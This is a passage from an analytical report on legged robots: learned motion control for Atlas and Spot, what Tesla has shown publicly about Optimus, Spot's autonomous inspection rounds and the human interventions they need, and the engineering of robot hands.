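The paper also uses simulation to compare the company's own predictive controller with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The figures below show the reported errors, converted to degrees.

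| Movement | Average joint error, predictive control | Average joint error, learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2.7° | 3.2° |
| Jog | 6.7° | 4.4° |
| Cartwheel | 13.6° | 5.0° |
| Handstand with a twist | failed | 8.4° |
| Roll on all fours | failed | 4.9° |
| Dance | failed | 5.5° |

For ordinary walking, the older predictive controller was slightly more accurate than the learned policy. It did worse on fast movements and on those whose contacts were hard to specify correctly. Sleiman and colleagues left out army crawls and forward rolls because the controller could handle contact only through the hands and feet. The learned policy had an advantage in this test because it had trained on the same movements.

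### Practising in simulation

With reinforcement learning, most of the computation happens before the robot moves. To teach Atlas a movement, Sleiman and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for about ten hours on one Nvidia graphics chip. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusted the policy to make well-rewarded commands more likely. An attempt ended early if the robot strayed too far from the movement or hit something too hard.

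A policy trained in only one simulated world tends to rely on details that are wrong in the real one. Engineers therefore vary the simulation, which is called domain randomisation. In this case, the coefficient of static friction at the feet ranged from 0.6 to 1.0, and the mass of each body part varied by 10 percent either way. The simulator also added noise to the sensor readings and gave the robot random shoves that changed its velocity by 0.5 m/s, enough to move a humanoid's capture point about 16 cm. Too much variation can make a policy overcautious or too aggressive.

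Delay is another difference between simulation and reality, and some training schemes vary it too. Sleiman and colleagues did not vary it during training, but they later tested its effect in simulation. Actuator delay reduced success more than any other disturbance they tried, although performance remained acceptable with random delays of up to three control steps. At 50 commands a second, three steps take 60 milliseconds, during which the lean of a 1 m pendulum grows by about 21 percent.

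After training, engineers copy the policy to the physical robot without training it further there. This works only if the simulation matches the robot closely enough, as Sleiman and colleagues showed on the G1, a smaller humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. They trained one set of policies with a model that included the linkages driving the robot's waist and ankles, and another with a model that ignored them. Both sets did about equally well in simulation. On the real robot, the policies trained without the linkages consistently failed at a cartwheel, a table-tennis routine and climbing down from a box.

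Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, tackled the same problem by fitting the simulator to the robot. They recorded Spot running and turning on command, gave simulated Spots the same commands, and compared the overall spread of joint positions, speeds and policy outputs. An optimisation program then adjusted eight uncertain simulator values for joint friction and the motors' torque and speed limits until the simulated data matched the real data more closely. They also measured how long commands took to reach the motors and added a fixed 5-millisecond delay to the simulation.

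With the policy trained in the improved simulator, Spot ran at a sustained 5.2 m/s on an outdoor running track. A policy trained without the fitted values reached 3.7 m/s, and the controller that Boston Dynamics supplies with Spot reaches 1.6 m/s. All three ran on the same hardware, so the software accounted for much of Spot's speed limit. The new policy, which was trained with friction coefficients as low as 0.3, also kept Spot upright on plexiglass covered with soapy water, even after a knee had hit the ground.

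### From a recorded movement to a robot's routine

A reward for moving forwards without falling can produce strange ways of walking, because it does not specify what the movement should look like. A recording of a person supplies that information. Sleiman and colleagues used motion-capture recordings, ordinary phone video and computer animation as sources.

Suppose someone films a dancer with a phone. Software reconstructs the dancer's movement in three dimensions, then fits it to the robot's proportions and joint limits. This second step, called retargeting, changes size and timing together so that a jump still lasts the right time for its height under gravity. Atlas may not be able to follow the resulting target poses exactly. For instance, the dancer's feet may slide in the reconstruction, or the robot's weight may be in the wrong place.

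Training turns the list into a movement the robot can perform. The policy earns points for staying close to the recording in several respects, including the position of the torso and the angles of the joints. Each term has the form

points = e^(−¼ × (error ÷ tolerance)²)

The tolerance for the torso's position is 40 cm, so a torso that far off course still earns 78 percent of the points for that term, and one 80 cm off earns 37 percent. This loose scoring lets the policy depart from the recording where following it exactly would make the robot fall. Other terms penalise jerky commands and exceeding the joints' limits, and the policy earns a fixed bonus for every step before the attempt ends.

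Practice starts at random points in the recording, more often where the policy has been failing. For difficult movements such as cartwheels, the simulator also applies a force that partly supports the torso, and removes it as the policy improves.

On the real robot, the policy receives the next pose in the recording 50 times a second. It also receives the torso's rotation, the direction of gravity, the angles and speeds of the joints, and its own previous command. From these it calculates a correction:

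commanded joint angle = recorded angle + learned correction

The recording determines which leg swings and when. If Atlas lands slightly off balance, it bends a knee or moves a hip to compensate. Converting a video takes minutes, so the team could film a movement in the morning, train during the day and run it on the robot that evening.

eWeek's *Boston Dynamics’ Atlas Humanoid Robot Runs, Fakes, and Kicks* describes the same approach applied to football. Engineers recorded real players with a motion-capture system and taught Atlas a trick in which it fakes a shot with the left leg, then crosses the right leg behind the standing leg to strike the ball. The article puts the training at a year of practice in 24 hours.

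### Running and acrobatics on the electric Atlas

Boston Dynamics and the RAI Institute announced in February 2025 that they would build a shared reinforcement-learning system for the electric Atlas, according to Boston Dynamics' *Partnership will focus on using reinforcement learning* (2025). The first widely seen results came on 19 March in a one-minute video of Atlas walking, running, crawling and breakdancing. RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025) says each manoeuvre required data from about 150 million simulator runs. Popular Science's *Humanoid robots are breakdancing, with mixed results* says Atlas walked and ran easily but crawled stiffly, and that its sweeping leg moves needed work.

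Sleiman and colleagues (2026) reported an average joint error of 2.3 degrees for a jog of about six seconds, 4.5 degrees for the breakdance and 5.9 degrees for a 17-second army crawl. When Atlas walked, it rolled from heel to toe and almost straightened its knees, as people do, because the recordings contained those details. Spot learned a handstand and a continuous backflip from animations by the same method. It also completed a barrel roll even though its motion sensor went beyond its measuring range in mid-air.

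These errors come from successful trials only. The paper reports consistent success over several trials of each movement, but gives a count only for the G1, which climbed up and down a 75 cm box in all five attempts. Five attempts are too few to rule out a high failure rate. The experiments used the research model of Atlas, which has 30 degrees of freedom, instead of the product version, which has 56. Each movement on the physical robots had its own policy. Sleiman and colleagues trained one policy on 15 Atlas movements, but ran it only in simulation.

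In 2026, Boston Dynamics filmed the research Atlas performing acrobatics in what it called a last push to test the limits of full-body control. TechEBlog's *Boston Dynamics Atlas Robot RAI Institute Airborne Cartwheel* notes that the video includes stumbles and a hard landing in which the robot lost part of a foot cover.

In November 2026 Boston Dynamics put Atlas on wheels instead of feet. In a video released on 9 November, the robot balanced on one wheel and did a 360-degree spinning jump. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) reports that it managed the jump on its first attempt. The engineers had again trained the movements in simulation. The company calls this version a research platform and does not intend to sell it.

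In Boston Dynamics' video, Atlas lifts a small refrigerator weighing 50 pounds (23 kg), and the researchers told TechRadar that it had lifted 100 pounds in the laboratory. Atlas has to brace its body against the load, because a heavy object held in front of the chest moves the combined centre of mass forwards. If a 90 kg robot holds a 23 kg refrigerator 40 cm in front of its own centre of mass, the combined centre moves forwards by about 8 cm, and the robot must lean back to compensate. eWeek's *Boston Dynamics Trained Humanoid Robot for Millions of Hours* reports that Atlas practised in simulation for millions of hours and that researchers could vary the object's weight and position, the friction and the strength of the motors. Workers also handle loads of uncertain weight, so the lift is closer to paid work than a cartwheel is, and better evidence of useful skill.

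### What Tesla has published on walking and running

Tesla also trains Optimus's whole-body movements by reinforcement learning in simulation, according to heise online's *Tesla Optimus Bot*. Mora reports in *Tesla’s Optimus Robot Proves It’s Got the Moves in a Recent Video* that when the company released a clip of Optimus dancing, Milan Kovac, then Tesla's head of Optimus engineering, said the robot had learned the moves this way and that the cable visible on its back was not holding it up.

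On 2 December 2025, Tesla posted a short clip of Optimus jogging across a laboratory floor, captioned "Just set a new PR [personal record] in the lab". OFweek's *Figure AI Edges Out Tesla Optimus With a 4.0 m/s Sprint Record* (2025) calls the gait highly natural and contrasts it with the slow, tentative walking of 2023. The Rundown Robotics pointed out that Tesla gave no speed or other measurements, and that stairs and outdoor ground remained to be tested. Without a measurement, the run cannot be compared with Spot's 5.2 m/s or with a rival humanoid's time.

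The clip shows that Optimus could run on a flat floor at least once, but that same month Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the robot's backward fall in Miami. The balance software did not prevent that fall, regardless of who was controlling the robot's arms. Teslarati's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 shows off a cleaner, factory-ready design* reports that Musk said on 31 March 2026 that the third generation was walking around but needed finishing touches before Tesla could show it. That statement also included no measurements. Tesla may have much better data internally, but the published evidence for Optimus's agility is considerably weaker than for Atlas's.

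### Does agility imply autonomy?

The policies behind these performances have no general competence, whereas a person who can do a cartwheel can almost certainly also find the kitchen and fetch a cup. The policies that Sleiman and colleagues ran on Atlas receive no description of a goal and no camera images, so the one that performs a football kick has no information about where a ball is. An engineer chooses the recording, so the performance is scripted motion with learned balance corrections.

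The G1's box climb shows how narrow such a skill can be. The robot did not see the box. Its training varied the starting distance by up to 10 cm and the starting direction by up to about 17 degrees, and every trial within those limits succeeded. Outside them, some attempts worked and others failed. A robot that understood it had to get onto the box could have looked for it and walked to a better starting position. The G1 also climbed a 55 cm box after training on heights between 70 and 80 cm, so the skill extended to some conditions outside its training, but the robot could not have decided to take a different route, such as stairs.

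Miller and colleagues' running policy for Spot follows a commanded speed and direction but does not choose them. At 5.2 m/s, Spot would cover the 2 to 4 m range of its depth cameras in roughly 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. Running faster makes it harder to find a safe path unless the robot can also see farther or react sooner.

Even control of the body is unfinished. Sleiman and colleagues assume flat ground that isn't slippery and leave uneven or soft surfaces to future work. Nikita Rudin, who runs Flexion Robotics, argues in TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026) that legged movement is still far from solved, partly because camera images add noise and make the transfer from simulation to real robots much harder. He has a commercial interest in this claim because his company works on the problem, but the limits stated in the Atlas paper support it.

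Agility still contributes to autonomy, because a robot that falls whenever someone bumps into it cannot work alone, however well it interprets instructions. The learned policies recover from many such disturbances without human help. They could also serve as the lowest control layer of a more independent robot. Sleiman and colleagues propose a planner that would turn a user's command into a rough sequence of movements for a general policy to carry out. They have not yet tested whether their policy can follow movements it was not trained on, an ability that would matter more to such a robot than another acrobatic skill.

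## Spot's inspection rounds without an operator

Spot's main job is to walk round factories and power plants, photograph gauges, measure the temperature of motors and listen for gas leaks. These rounds are the best-documented independent work by any of the three robots, because Boston Dynamics publishes manuals for the navigation software and a British research group counted how often its Spot needed help.

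### Recording the route

An operator first has to steer Spot along the whole route from a tablet, including any stairs, using a feature called Autowalk. The operator stops at each pump or gauge to record what the robot should do there. Cognite, an industrial software company, suggests replaying the recording at the end to check that Spot can follow the route by itself.

During the drive, Spot records a map of waypoints and edges. A waypoint is a place the robot can walk to, stored with a snapshot of what the sensors detected there. Spot places one about every 2 m, according to Boston Dynamics' *Components of Navigation*, so a 1 km route has roughly 500. An edge links two waypoints and stores their relative position and information about the stretch between them, such as a speed limit or the presence of stairs.

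Boston Dynamics' *Autonomy Technical Summary* explains that the map is accurate only locally and has no single set of coordinates for the whole building. Spot measures its position afresh against each waypoint it reaches, so errors do not build up as it walks. Without these measurements, if every edge were 1 cm too long, the error would reach 5 m after 500 edges.

Operators can load the same map onto other robots, so one recording drive can serve a fleet. The map does not update itself, so if workers move a row of shelving, the old snapshots no longer match the surroundings, and someone may have to record that part again.

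### Finding the way

After loading a map, the operator has to set Spot's starting position on it, either by entering it or by placing the robot near a fiducial, a printed marker fixed to a wall or a piece of equipment. Spot then tracks its position by comparing live sensor data with the stored snapshots.

One common way to do such matching is called iterative closest point. Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024), in *AutoInspect*, use it in a navigation system that the University of Oxford and the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) tested on Spot. The software takes the latest laser scan, pairs each point in it with the nearest point on the map, and finds the shift and rotation of the scan that minimise

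sum of (distance between each scan point and its partner on the map)²

It then pairs the points again and repeats the calculation until the fit stops improving. The Oxford system updates the robot's position this way twice a second. Between updates, Spot covers 80 cm at full speed, and the movement of its legs provides an estimate of its position.

Matching a scan to the map requires distinctive surroundings and a reasonable first guess of the robot's position. In a long bare corridor, a scan fits the map almost equally well a metre further along. Spot's software also has difficulty in large empty areas. Customers can put up more fiducials there or fit Spot with a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances up to 100 m, far beyond the range of the built-in depth cameras.

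If something blocks the path, Spot first tries to walk around it. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes* for software version 4.1, the robot may stray up to 25 cm from the recorded path in the strict setting, 1.5 m by default, and 6 m with an experimental long-range planner. The company advises caution with the long-range planner because the robot could walk into a dangerous area. Spot can also look for another route on the map.

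When all of this fails, Spot may leave the edges and use its sensors to find a clear path to a nearby waypoint. Boston Dynamics' *Directed Exploration* gives an example in which door A was open and door B was closed during the recording, but someone later closes A and opens B. Spot detects that it can get through B to a waypoint further along the route, and carries on from there. If both doors were closed, it would need an arm or a person to open one.

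### Readings, charging and the fleet software

A mission is the program for one round. Boston Dynamics writes missions as behaviour trees, a format also used to control video-game characters. The software runs through the tree repeatedly, and each branch reports whether it is running, has succeeded or has failed. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Mission Service*, Spot walks back and forth between two places ten times. On every pass, the software also checks the battery, and once the charge is down to 20 percent, it stops the walk and sends the robot home. Other branches can repeat a failed step or try an alternative.

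At an inspection point, Spot might aim a zoom camera at a gauge, take a thermal image of a motor or use an array of microphones to find a compressed-air leak. An optional setting makes it tap its front left foot twice if it finds an anomaly.

To recharge, Spot walks to a dock and locates it by looking for a printed tag. Boston Dynamics' *Docking* describes two cones that guide the robot into position and sink under it to reveal the electrical connector. The company recommends allowing 30 seconds for docking. The dock also has a fast network connection for downloading the readings. If the battery runs low during a round, Spot can charge at any available dock and then continue, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Dock* (2020).

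Charging takes up much of Spot's day. At 25°C, the dock takes about 50 minutes to charge the battery to 80 percent. With extra equipment running, that charge lasts about 48 minutes, so Spot can work at most just under half the time. At 35°C, the same charge takes two and a half hours, and the limit falls to about a quarter of the time. A site that wants a robot on patrol at all times needs several.

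Customers use a program called Orbit to schedule missions, block out maintenance periods, follow their robots on a map and compare readings over time. The Boston Dynamics page *Orbit* says the program also uses AI models that interpret images, including Google's Gemini Robotics. Orbit can send an alert when a machine looks faulty and generate a work order for the repair. On the same page, Kim Ki-hwan, a researcher at the steelmaker POSCO, says his team uses Orbit to adjust map parameters, schedule missions and review data. So people still have some work to do even when nothing goes wrong on the rounds.

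### When the robot needs a person

Boston Dynamics' *Improving Predictability with Robotic Inspection*, a sales brochure from May 2025, claims that Spot "operates without interventions" because it charges itself, walks around new obstacles and gets up after a fall. The company's technical manual *GraphNav and Robot Locomotion*, however, lists twelve kinds of error that can interrupt a route, including falls, hardware faults and a failed lidar.

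| Problem | What Spot or its software can do | When it needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked path | walk round the obstacle or take another route | when no route works |
| Low battery | go to a dock, charge and resume | when it cannot reach or use a dock |
| Failed inspection | retry, continue, or return to the dock and try later | when the mission is set to ask a person |
| Lost position | report that it is lost | whenever this happens |
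| Fall | get up again | when it cannot get up or is damaged |
| Lost connection | walk back automatically, if this function is on | when the connection does not return |

Spot's dependence on an operator is clearest when it gets lost. According to Boston Dynamics, the robot does not try to recover by itself, so an operator has to notice the warning and set its position again. Some customers have written software to help with this. In places that change often, operators can also make Spot's software slower to declare the robot lost. This reduces interruptions, but Spot may then keep walking with a wrong estimate of its position. The option is therefore meant only for places without hazards such as an unprotected drop, according to the release notes.

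A mission can also pause until a question is answered, such as the manual's example, "Is it safe to cross the street?" Either another program or a human supervisor can answer, and DroneDeploy's *Missions* describes how a company's own software can pass the question on and return the reply. An answer from a person is an intervention, although it may take only a few seconds and requires no site visit. One supervisor could answer for many robots, so the labour saved may be large even where the robots are not fully independent.

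A customer may not want a robot to act alone in every situation. When Spot loses contact with its operator, for example, the AutoReturn function brings it back. Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* warns that the robot may cover unexpected distances without supervision and endanger people nearby. The document recommends keeping the permitted distance, and the time Spot can move without operator control, as short as possible.

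### Two robots in Singapore

The most substantial recent figures come from the Singapore site of GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker. In a press release of 17 November 2026, Boston Dynamics (2026) reported that two Spots there had travelled nearly 900 km and completed more than 90,000 inspections since April, with a 99 percent mission success rate. The robots work in the sub-fab, the cramped area under the production floor that holds pumps and pipes (International Business Times Australia, *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal*).

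On average, each robot covered about 2 km and made about 200 inspections a day, or one every 10 m. Spot can walk 2 km in 21 minutes at top speed, so even at a much slower pace the robots must have spent most of the day taking readings, charging or waiting. The figures are impressive because two robots kept up this average for around seven months, though a human inspector could easily walk the daily distance.

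The 99 percent figure is harder to interpret because the press release defines neither a mission nor a success. In Boston Dynamics' software, a mission can contain any number of inspections, and one failed step doesn't necessarily make the whole mission fail, so the figure does not mean that Spot read 99 out of 100 gauges correctly. A mission could also count as successful if a supervisor answered a question partway through or someone freed the robot so it could continue.

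The companies also did not publish the number of missions. If an average mission had 50 inspections, there were about 1,800 missions, and 18 of them failed, or one about every 12 days. If it had ten, there were 9,000 missions and 90 failures, or one every two or three days. Staff would notice the difference, especially if each failure meant fetching a robot from the sub-fab.

The press release also says that GlobalFoundries "redeployed 875 routine inspections in just two weeks" with the latest hardware and software. International Business Times Australia takes this to mean that the company moved the inspections onto the robots. Older Spots could equally have been doing them already, and staff transferred them to new ones. Either way, this suggests that a large set of inspections takes weeks rather than months to set up.

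All of these figures come from Boston Dynamics and GlobalFoundries, and nobody outside the two companies appears to have checked them. GlobalFoundries is closer to Boston Dynamics than an ordinary buyer, since it will also test Atlas. But it does not belong to Hyundai, and after more than four years of using Spot in Vermont, it is extending the programme to New York and Germany. It would be unlikely to do that if the robots caused more trouble than they saved. Its use of Spot is therefore better evidence of practical value than Hyundai's use of Atlas in its own plants.

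### What researchers counted in a fusion reactor

In early 2024, Staniaszek and colleagues installed a Spot in the main hall of the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion reactor in Oxfordshire that had recently stopped its experiments. For 35 days the robot inspected the hall and measured temperature, humidity and gamma radiation. The researchers replaced Boston Dynamics' mapping and mission software with their own, which ran on a 1.5 kg package of sensors and computing hardware on the robot's back, but they used Spot's built-in walking, obstacle avoidance and docking. The results therefore apply to this combination, and a standard Spot might do better or worse.

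Staniaszek and colleagues counted human interventions, which Boston Dynamics and GlobalFoundries did not report. Over the 35 days, the robot completed 81 missions and walked 15 km, and people intervened 16 times. The mean time between interventions, excluding minor ones, was 140 hours, and the longest run without a serious one was 15 days.

The average of 140 hours between serious interventions evidently includes the time Spot spent on its dock. Thirty-five days are 840 hours, so the figure implies about six serious interventions. The average falls to about 52 hours when all 16 interventions are counted. Walking 15 km takes 2.6 hours at Spot's top speed, or a little over five at half that speed, so even with time for taking readings, the robot probably stood still for most of the 840 hours. It needed some kind of help about once per kilometre.

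At that rate, the two robots in Singapore would have needed help about 960 times, or four to five times a day. They probably did much better, because they run a mature product while the Oxford system was experimental, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

A longer version of the paper by Staniaszek and colleagues also describes a 49-day trial at a nearby robotics test facility, which included 14 uninterrupted days. It compares both results with two older projects that used wheeled robots. In the European project STRANDS, a robot in an indoor workplace or care home ran for 28 days without interruption. Another group's CoBots covered more than 1,000 km in a university office building. Robots could therefore already run for long periods and cover long distances on a known site before Spot. Spot's legs allow similar work in industrial buildings with stairs and steps, where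 a wheeled robot could not go.

Before the long trials, the group ran shorter ones at a mine, an operational chemical plant, a decommissioned nuclear power plant and a construction site, which helped it find and fix weaknesses in the system. In these shorter trials, the first autonomous mission could start less than an hour after arrival at a new site, although a person still had to drive the robot round to make the map. According to the paper, little published work covers long autonomous operation in industry, probably because companies treat the information as commercially sensitive.

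### How widely customers use it

Boston Dynamics has more than 500 Spot customers in 46 countries, according to Digital Trends. Roughly 1,500 robots are in use, an average of about three per customer. The company's 2025 brochure gives two fleet sizes, "over 1,000 robots" in customers' hands and "thousands" deployed. The current total supports the lower figure, unless "thousands" includes robots that have since gone out of service.

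Tallyfy's *Boston Dynamics Spot, Stretch and Atlas*, a software vendor's summary of material from Boston Dynamics, reports more than 1 million automated data captures for 2023. At the pace of the two robots in Singapore, about 14 Spots could have made a million inspections in a year. Data captures and inspections may not be quite the same thing, but the fleet is so much larger than 14 that most Spots in 2023 probably did far fewer rounds than the Singapore robots, or did other work.

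Tallyfy also reports that Spot helped the brewer AB InBev cut average repair times at one brewery from a few months to 13 days. This is evidence that Spot's readings were useful, but it does not show how independent the robot was, since they would have been just as useful if someone had steered it.

Boston Dynamics estimates in its brochure that Spot brings a typical manufacturing customer $252,000 in benefits a year, of which $182,300 comes from fewer breakdowns and only $30,200 from saved working time. If that is right, Spot replaces a modest amount of human labour, and most of its value comes from finding faults that staff would otherwise have found too late.

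### Looking and touching

Inspection suits a robot like Spot because the robot rarely has to change anything. If Spot takes a bad photo of a gauge, it can take another, and a ten-second delay does no harm. A robot that turns the wrong valve may not get a second attempt. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes the usual inspection robot as one that repeats a planned route and records data for people to interpret. It suggests that a more capable AI model could respond to an abnormal gauge by looking from another angle, checking the related valve and filing a report with the evidence. Someone would still have to repair the fault.

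On the three axes of the ALFUS scheme, Spot's rounds score high on human independence, low on mission complexity and somewhere in between on environmental complexity. A working plant has stairs, people and misplaced pallets, but the route is known and staff can put up fiducial markers where the robot has trouble.

Some customers use none of Spot's autonomous functions. In *Assessment of the Utilization of Quadruped Robots in Pharmaceutical Research and Development* (2023), researchers teleoperated Spot through a laboratory from an office computer, steering by its cameras, to read the displays of instruments that had lost their network connection. The study also found that Spot's low height limited what it could see and how well it could handle things on a laboratory bench.

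Customers can add an arm with a gripper, which in principle lets Spot open doors and move objects. Boston Dynamics advertises that users can operate the arm manually from anywhere through Orbit, which is useful at a dangerous site but puts a person back in control. Some of the company's programming examples for the arm are rudimentary. In one, Spot draws with chalk but pauses so the user can put the chalk in the gripper. In version 4.1, drawing on a wall was still a test feature.

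Opening doors matters most for the rounds because a closed door can cut off part of a building. Programmers can mark a stretch of the route where the navigation software must call another program before Spot continues. That program might check whether a crossing is clear or use the arm to open a door. Boston Dynamics describes this mechanism without giving a success rate, and even a small failure rate adds up over a round. If Spot opened each door 98 percent of the time, it would get through every door on only 82 percent of rounds with ten doors. To complete 99 percent of those rounds, it would have to open each door about 99.9 percent of the time.

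## Robot hands

Spot normally has no hand, so a closed door can stop it. Atlas and Optimus each have two hands and need them for almost everything their makers want them to do, since their legs mainly carry them to the job.

### Why hands are harder than legs

The newest Atlas hand has 13 degrees of freedom, one more than Spot's four legs combined, in about the space of a large human hand. Every joint needs a motor, gearing and sensors, yet the fingers must be thin enough to reach a trigger. In *How the Gripper ‘Hand’ on the Boston Dynamics Atlas Humanoid Robot*, Dorn quotes Boston Dynamics engineers who count grippers among the most intricate parts of a humanoid because so many motors and sensors must fit in a small space.

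Feet also make simpler contact than hands. A foot meets the floor in much the same way at every step, so engineers can simulate the contact fairly well. Fingers touch objects of any shape, weight and slipperiness, often in several places at once, and as they close they block the robot's cameras from seeing the points of contact.

People cope with this by feel. The Robot Report describes human muscles as imprecise actuators that do precise work because a rich network of sensors keeps correcting them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks cites a 1979 count of about 17,000 light-touch receptors in the hairless skin of one hand, including around 1,000 at each fingertip.

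Fingers also wear out, because they rub against rough parts and knock into tables, and their gears and bearings are tiny. Brooks says in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Most industrial robots still pick things up with suction cups or two parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s.

### Holding a wet glass

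Suppose a robot holds a glass between two fingers, one on each side. Only friction keeps the glass from falling. At each finger, friction can carry at most the friction coefficient *μ* times the force *N* with which the finger presses. The two fingers together must carry the weight *mg*, so

2*μN* ≥ *mg*, or *N* ≥ *mg* ÷ (2*μ*)

A 0.3 kg glass weighs 2.9 newtons. To hold it between two fingers when it is dry, each finger must press with at least 3.7 newtons if the friction coefficient is 0.4. If wetting the glass lowers the coefficient to 0.1, each finger must press with at least 14.7 newtons, or 24.5 newtons if the glass also contains 0.2 kg of water.

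The robot's cameras may show that a glass is wet, but they do not show the friction coefficient. The robot does better to grip gently at first and tighten its grip when the glass begins to slip. If it always squeezed hard, it would crush a plastic cup and might crack a wine glass.

A robot hand has very little time to react when a glass starts to slip. If each finger presses with 5 newtons, a dry glass is secure. When a soapy patch reaches the fingertips, friction can support only 1 newton of its weight, and the glass accelerates downwards at about 6.5 m/s². It slides 0.3 mm in the first 10 milliseconds and 3.2 cm in the first 100. A camera that takes 30 images a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, and the software still has to interpret it. A touch sensor that takes a thousand readings a second can detect the slip while the glass has barely moved. Human fingertips have receptors that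 detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slide.

Besides detecting slip, the hand has to control how hard it presses. Commanding a finger position is a poor way to control that force. If a soft fingertip compresses by 1 mm for every 5 newtons, the dry and wet grips differ by only 2.2 mm of travel, which is hidden from view behind the finger.

The hand can instead estimate the force from the current in its motors, since more current means more torque. Friction in the gearing makes this estimate less accurate. At a fingertip 8 cm from the knuckle, 0.1 newton-metres of unexplained torque makes the force uncertain by 1.25 newtons, a third of the dry grip force. A good hand therefore needs low-friction gearing or sensors in its skin, and preferably both.

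Washing up makes the problem worse because the sponge also pushes on the glass. If the sponge pushes a wet, empty glass sideways across the fingertips with a force of 5 newtons, each finger has to press with 29 newtons. Musk has promised that Optimus will do the washing up, which is a much harder test of a hand than passing a packet of snacks to a visitor.

### Atlas's hands

The first gripper on the electric Atlas had two fingers. Its successor added a thumb that swivels to face the fingers, which gives it much of the range of a five-fingered hand, according to heise online's *Three-finger gripper*. This version had seven degrees of freedom, touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palm. Boston Dynamics says the gripper lets Atlas recognise when it has dropped something or lost its grip. The company chose not to copy the human hand because Atlas's hands must lift heavy objects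 and survive when the robot hits a table or falls.

Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour for Atlas, told Popular Science that the gripper could pick up almost anything (*Robot hands are becoming more human*). Using an object is harder than picking it up. To work a drill, for example, the hand has to hold the handle steady with some fingers while another pulls the trigger.

Boston Dynamics presented a four-fingered hand for its Atlas humanoid on 1 October 2026. The thumb has four degrees of freedom and each of the other fingers has three. The fingers can spread sideways, and the tip of the thumb can slide along and across the other fingers. Pressure sensors cover the fingertips and palm. Metro Libre's *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* reports that all the joints use the same type of actuator and that the hand, like the previous one, can carry more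 than 45 kg.

The motors in Atlas's hand sit in the joints, with no tendons or cables that could stretch or snap. When a finger hits something, its joints yield, which protects the gears. A technician can replace each actuator block separately, and Boston Dynamics is preparing to make up to 100,000 hands a year, according to KultureGeek's *Boston Dynamics redessine la main d'Atlas pour préparer sa production*.

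The design's most visible compromise is the missing little finger. Pplware's *Por que motivo a nova mão do robô humanoide Atlas não tem* reports that the engineers taped their own little and ring fingers together for a day, then described what they could no longer do. They decided that a fifth finger did not justify three more actuators, which would add cost, bulk and risk of breakdown. The hand is also slightly larger than a typical human one, and the motors in its fingers put weight at the end of the arm, where it is hardest for the shoulder to lift.

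In the company's video, Atlas fits a bit into a drill and bores a hole in a piece of wood. It also tightens a small nut, spins a drumstick and rolls two golf balls around in one hand, according to the South Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun*. Mynet's *Boston Dynamics, Atlas’ın yeni ellerini tanıttı* reports that Atlas rolled the golf balls autonomously but that an operator controlled it during the drilling. Infobae's *Este robot humanoide mueve las manos como un humano* (2026) also describes the drilling as teleoperated.

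The drilling therefore shows only that the hand can physically use a tool made for people. The golf balls are better evidence of autonomy, because they roll and touch each other in ways nobody can script exactly. Even so, this is one rehearsed task in a company video, with no success rate reported.

### The Optimus hand

Tesla has stayed closer to human anatomy, with a five-fingered hand. In the design Tesla described in late 2024, the motors sit in the forearm, like most of the muscles that bend human fingers, and pull on cables that act as tendons. This keeps the fingers slim and the hand light. The human shape also makes it easier to transfer each finger's movements from a video of a person to the robot.

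Figures for the current version come from weak sources. New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) gives 22 degrees of freedom for the hand and 50 actuators in total. If the 50 actuators cover both hands and forearms, each side has 25, which matches the figure in Humanoid.Guide's directory and would leave three for each wrist.

Tendons make force control more difficult. A cable loses tension to friction wherever it bends round a guide, according to

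tension at the finger = tension at the motor × e^(−*μθ*)

where *μ* is the friction coefficient between cable and guide, and *θ* is the total angle of the bends in radians. With a coefficient of 0.1 and bends that add up to 180 degrees, 27 percent of the pull is lost on the way. A motor that pulls hard enough for 14.7 newtons at the fingertip would deliver only 10.7, and the wet glass would slip. The loss also changes as the wrist bends and the cable wears. The control software can correct for some of this, but a tendon-driven hand has a particular need for touch sensors at the fingertips.

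Some of those sensors malfunctioned, according to Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată*, which summarises reporting by the technology publication The Information. Tesla is developing a "sensing glove" for the next version of the robot, so that technicians can replace the touch sensors without replacing the hand. The hand and forearm contain more than 100 screws and other small parts, and workers still do much of the assembly manually. Citing the same reporting, Lambert (2026) writes in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that the hands are fragile and that suppliers cannot maintain their quality at high volume.

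Particle News cites the Chinese outlet LatePost, whose source in Tesla's supply chain said that hands used in training to sort parcels lasted about six weeks and cost more than $6,000 each. At that rate, a robot would need nearly nine pairs a year, costing at least $104,000, or five times the $20,000 often quoted as a future price for the whole robot. The six-week estimate comes from one unnamed source and dates from 2025, before the third generation, so it is weak evidence of how long today's hands last.

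Tesla acknowledges that Optimus's hand is unfinished. On the company's earnings call on 21 October 2026, an analyst asked which parts of the robot were still changing. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that an Optimus engineer named the hand as one of the hardest pieces of hardware, along with custom gears whose reliability still worries the team. Musk agreed that the hand was the main issue. He said that the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still withstand constant wear, and that a robot's skin cannot heal.

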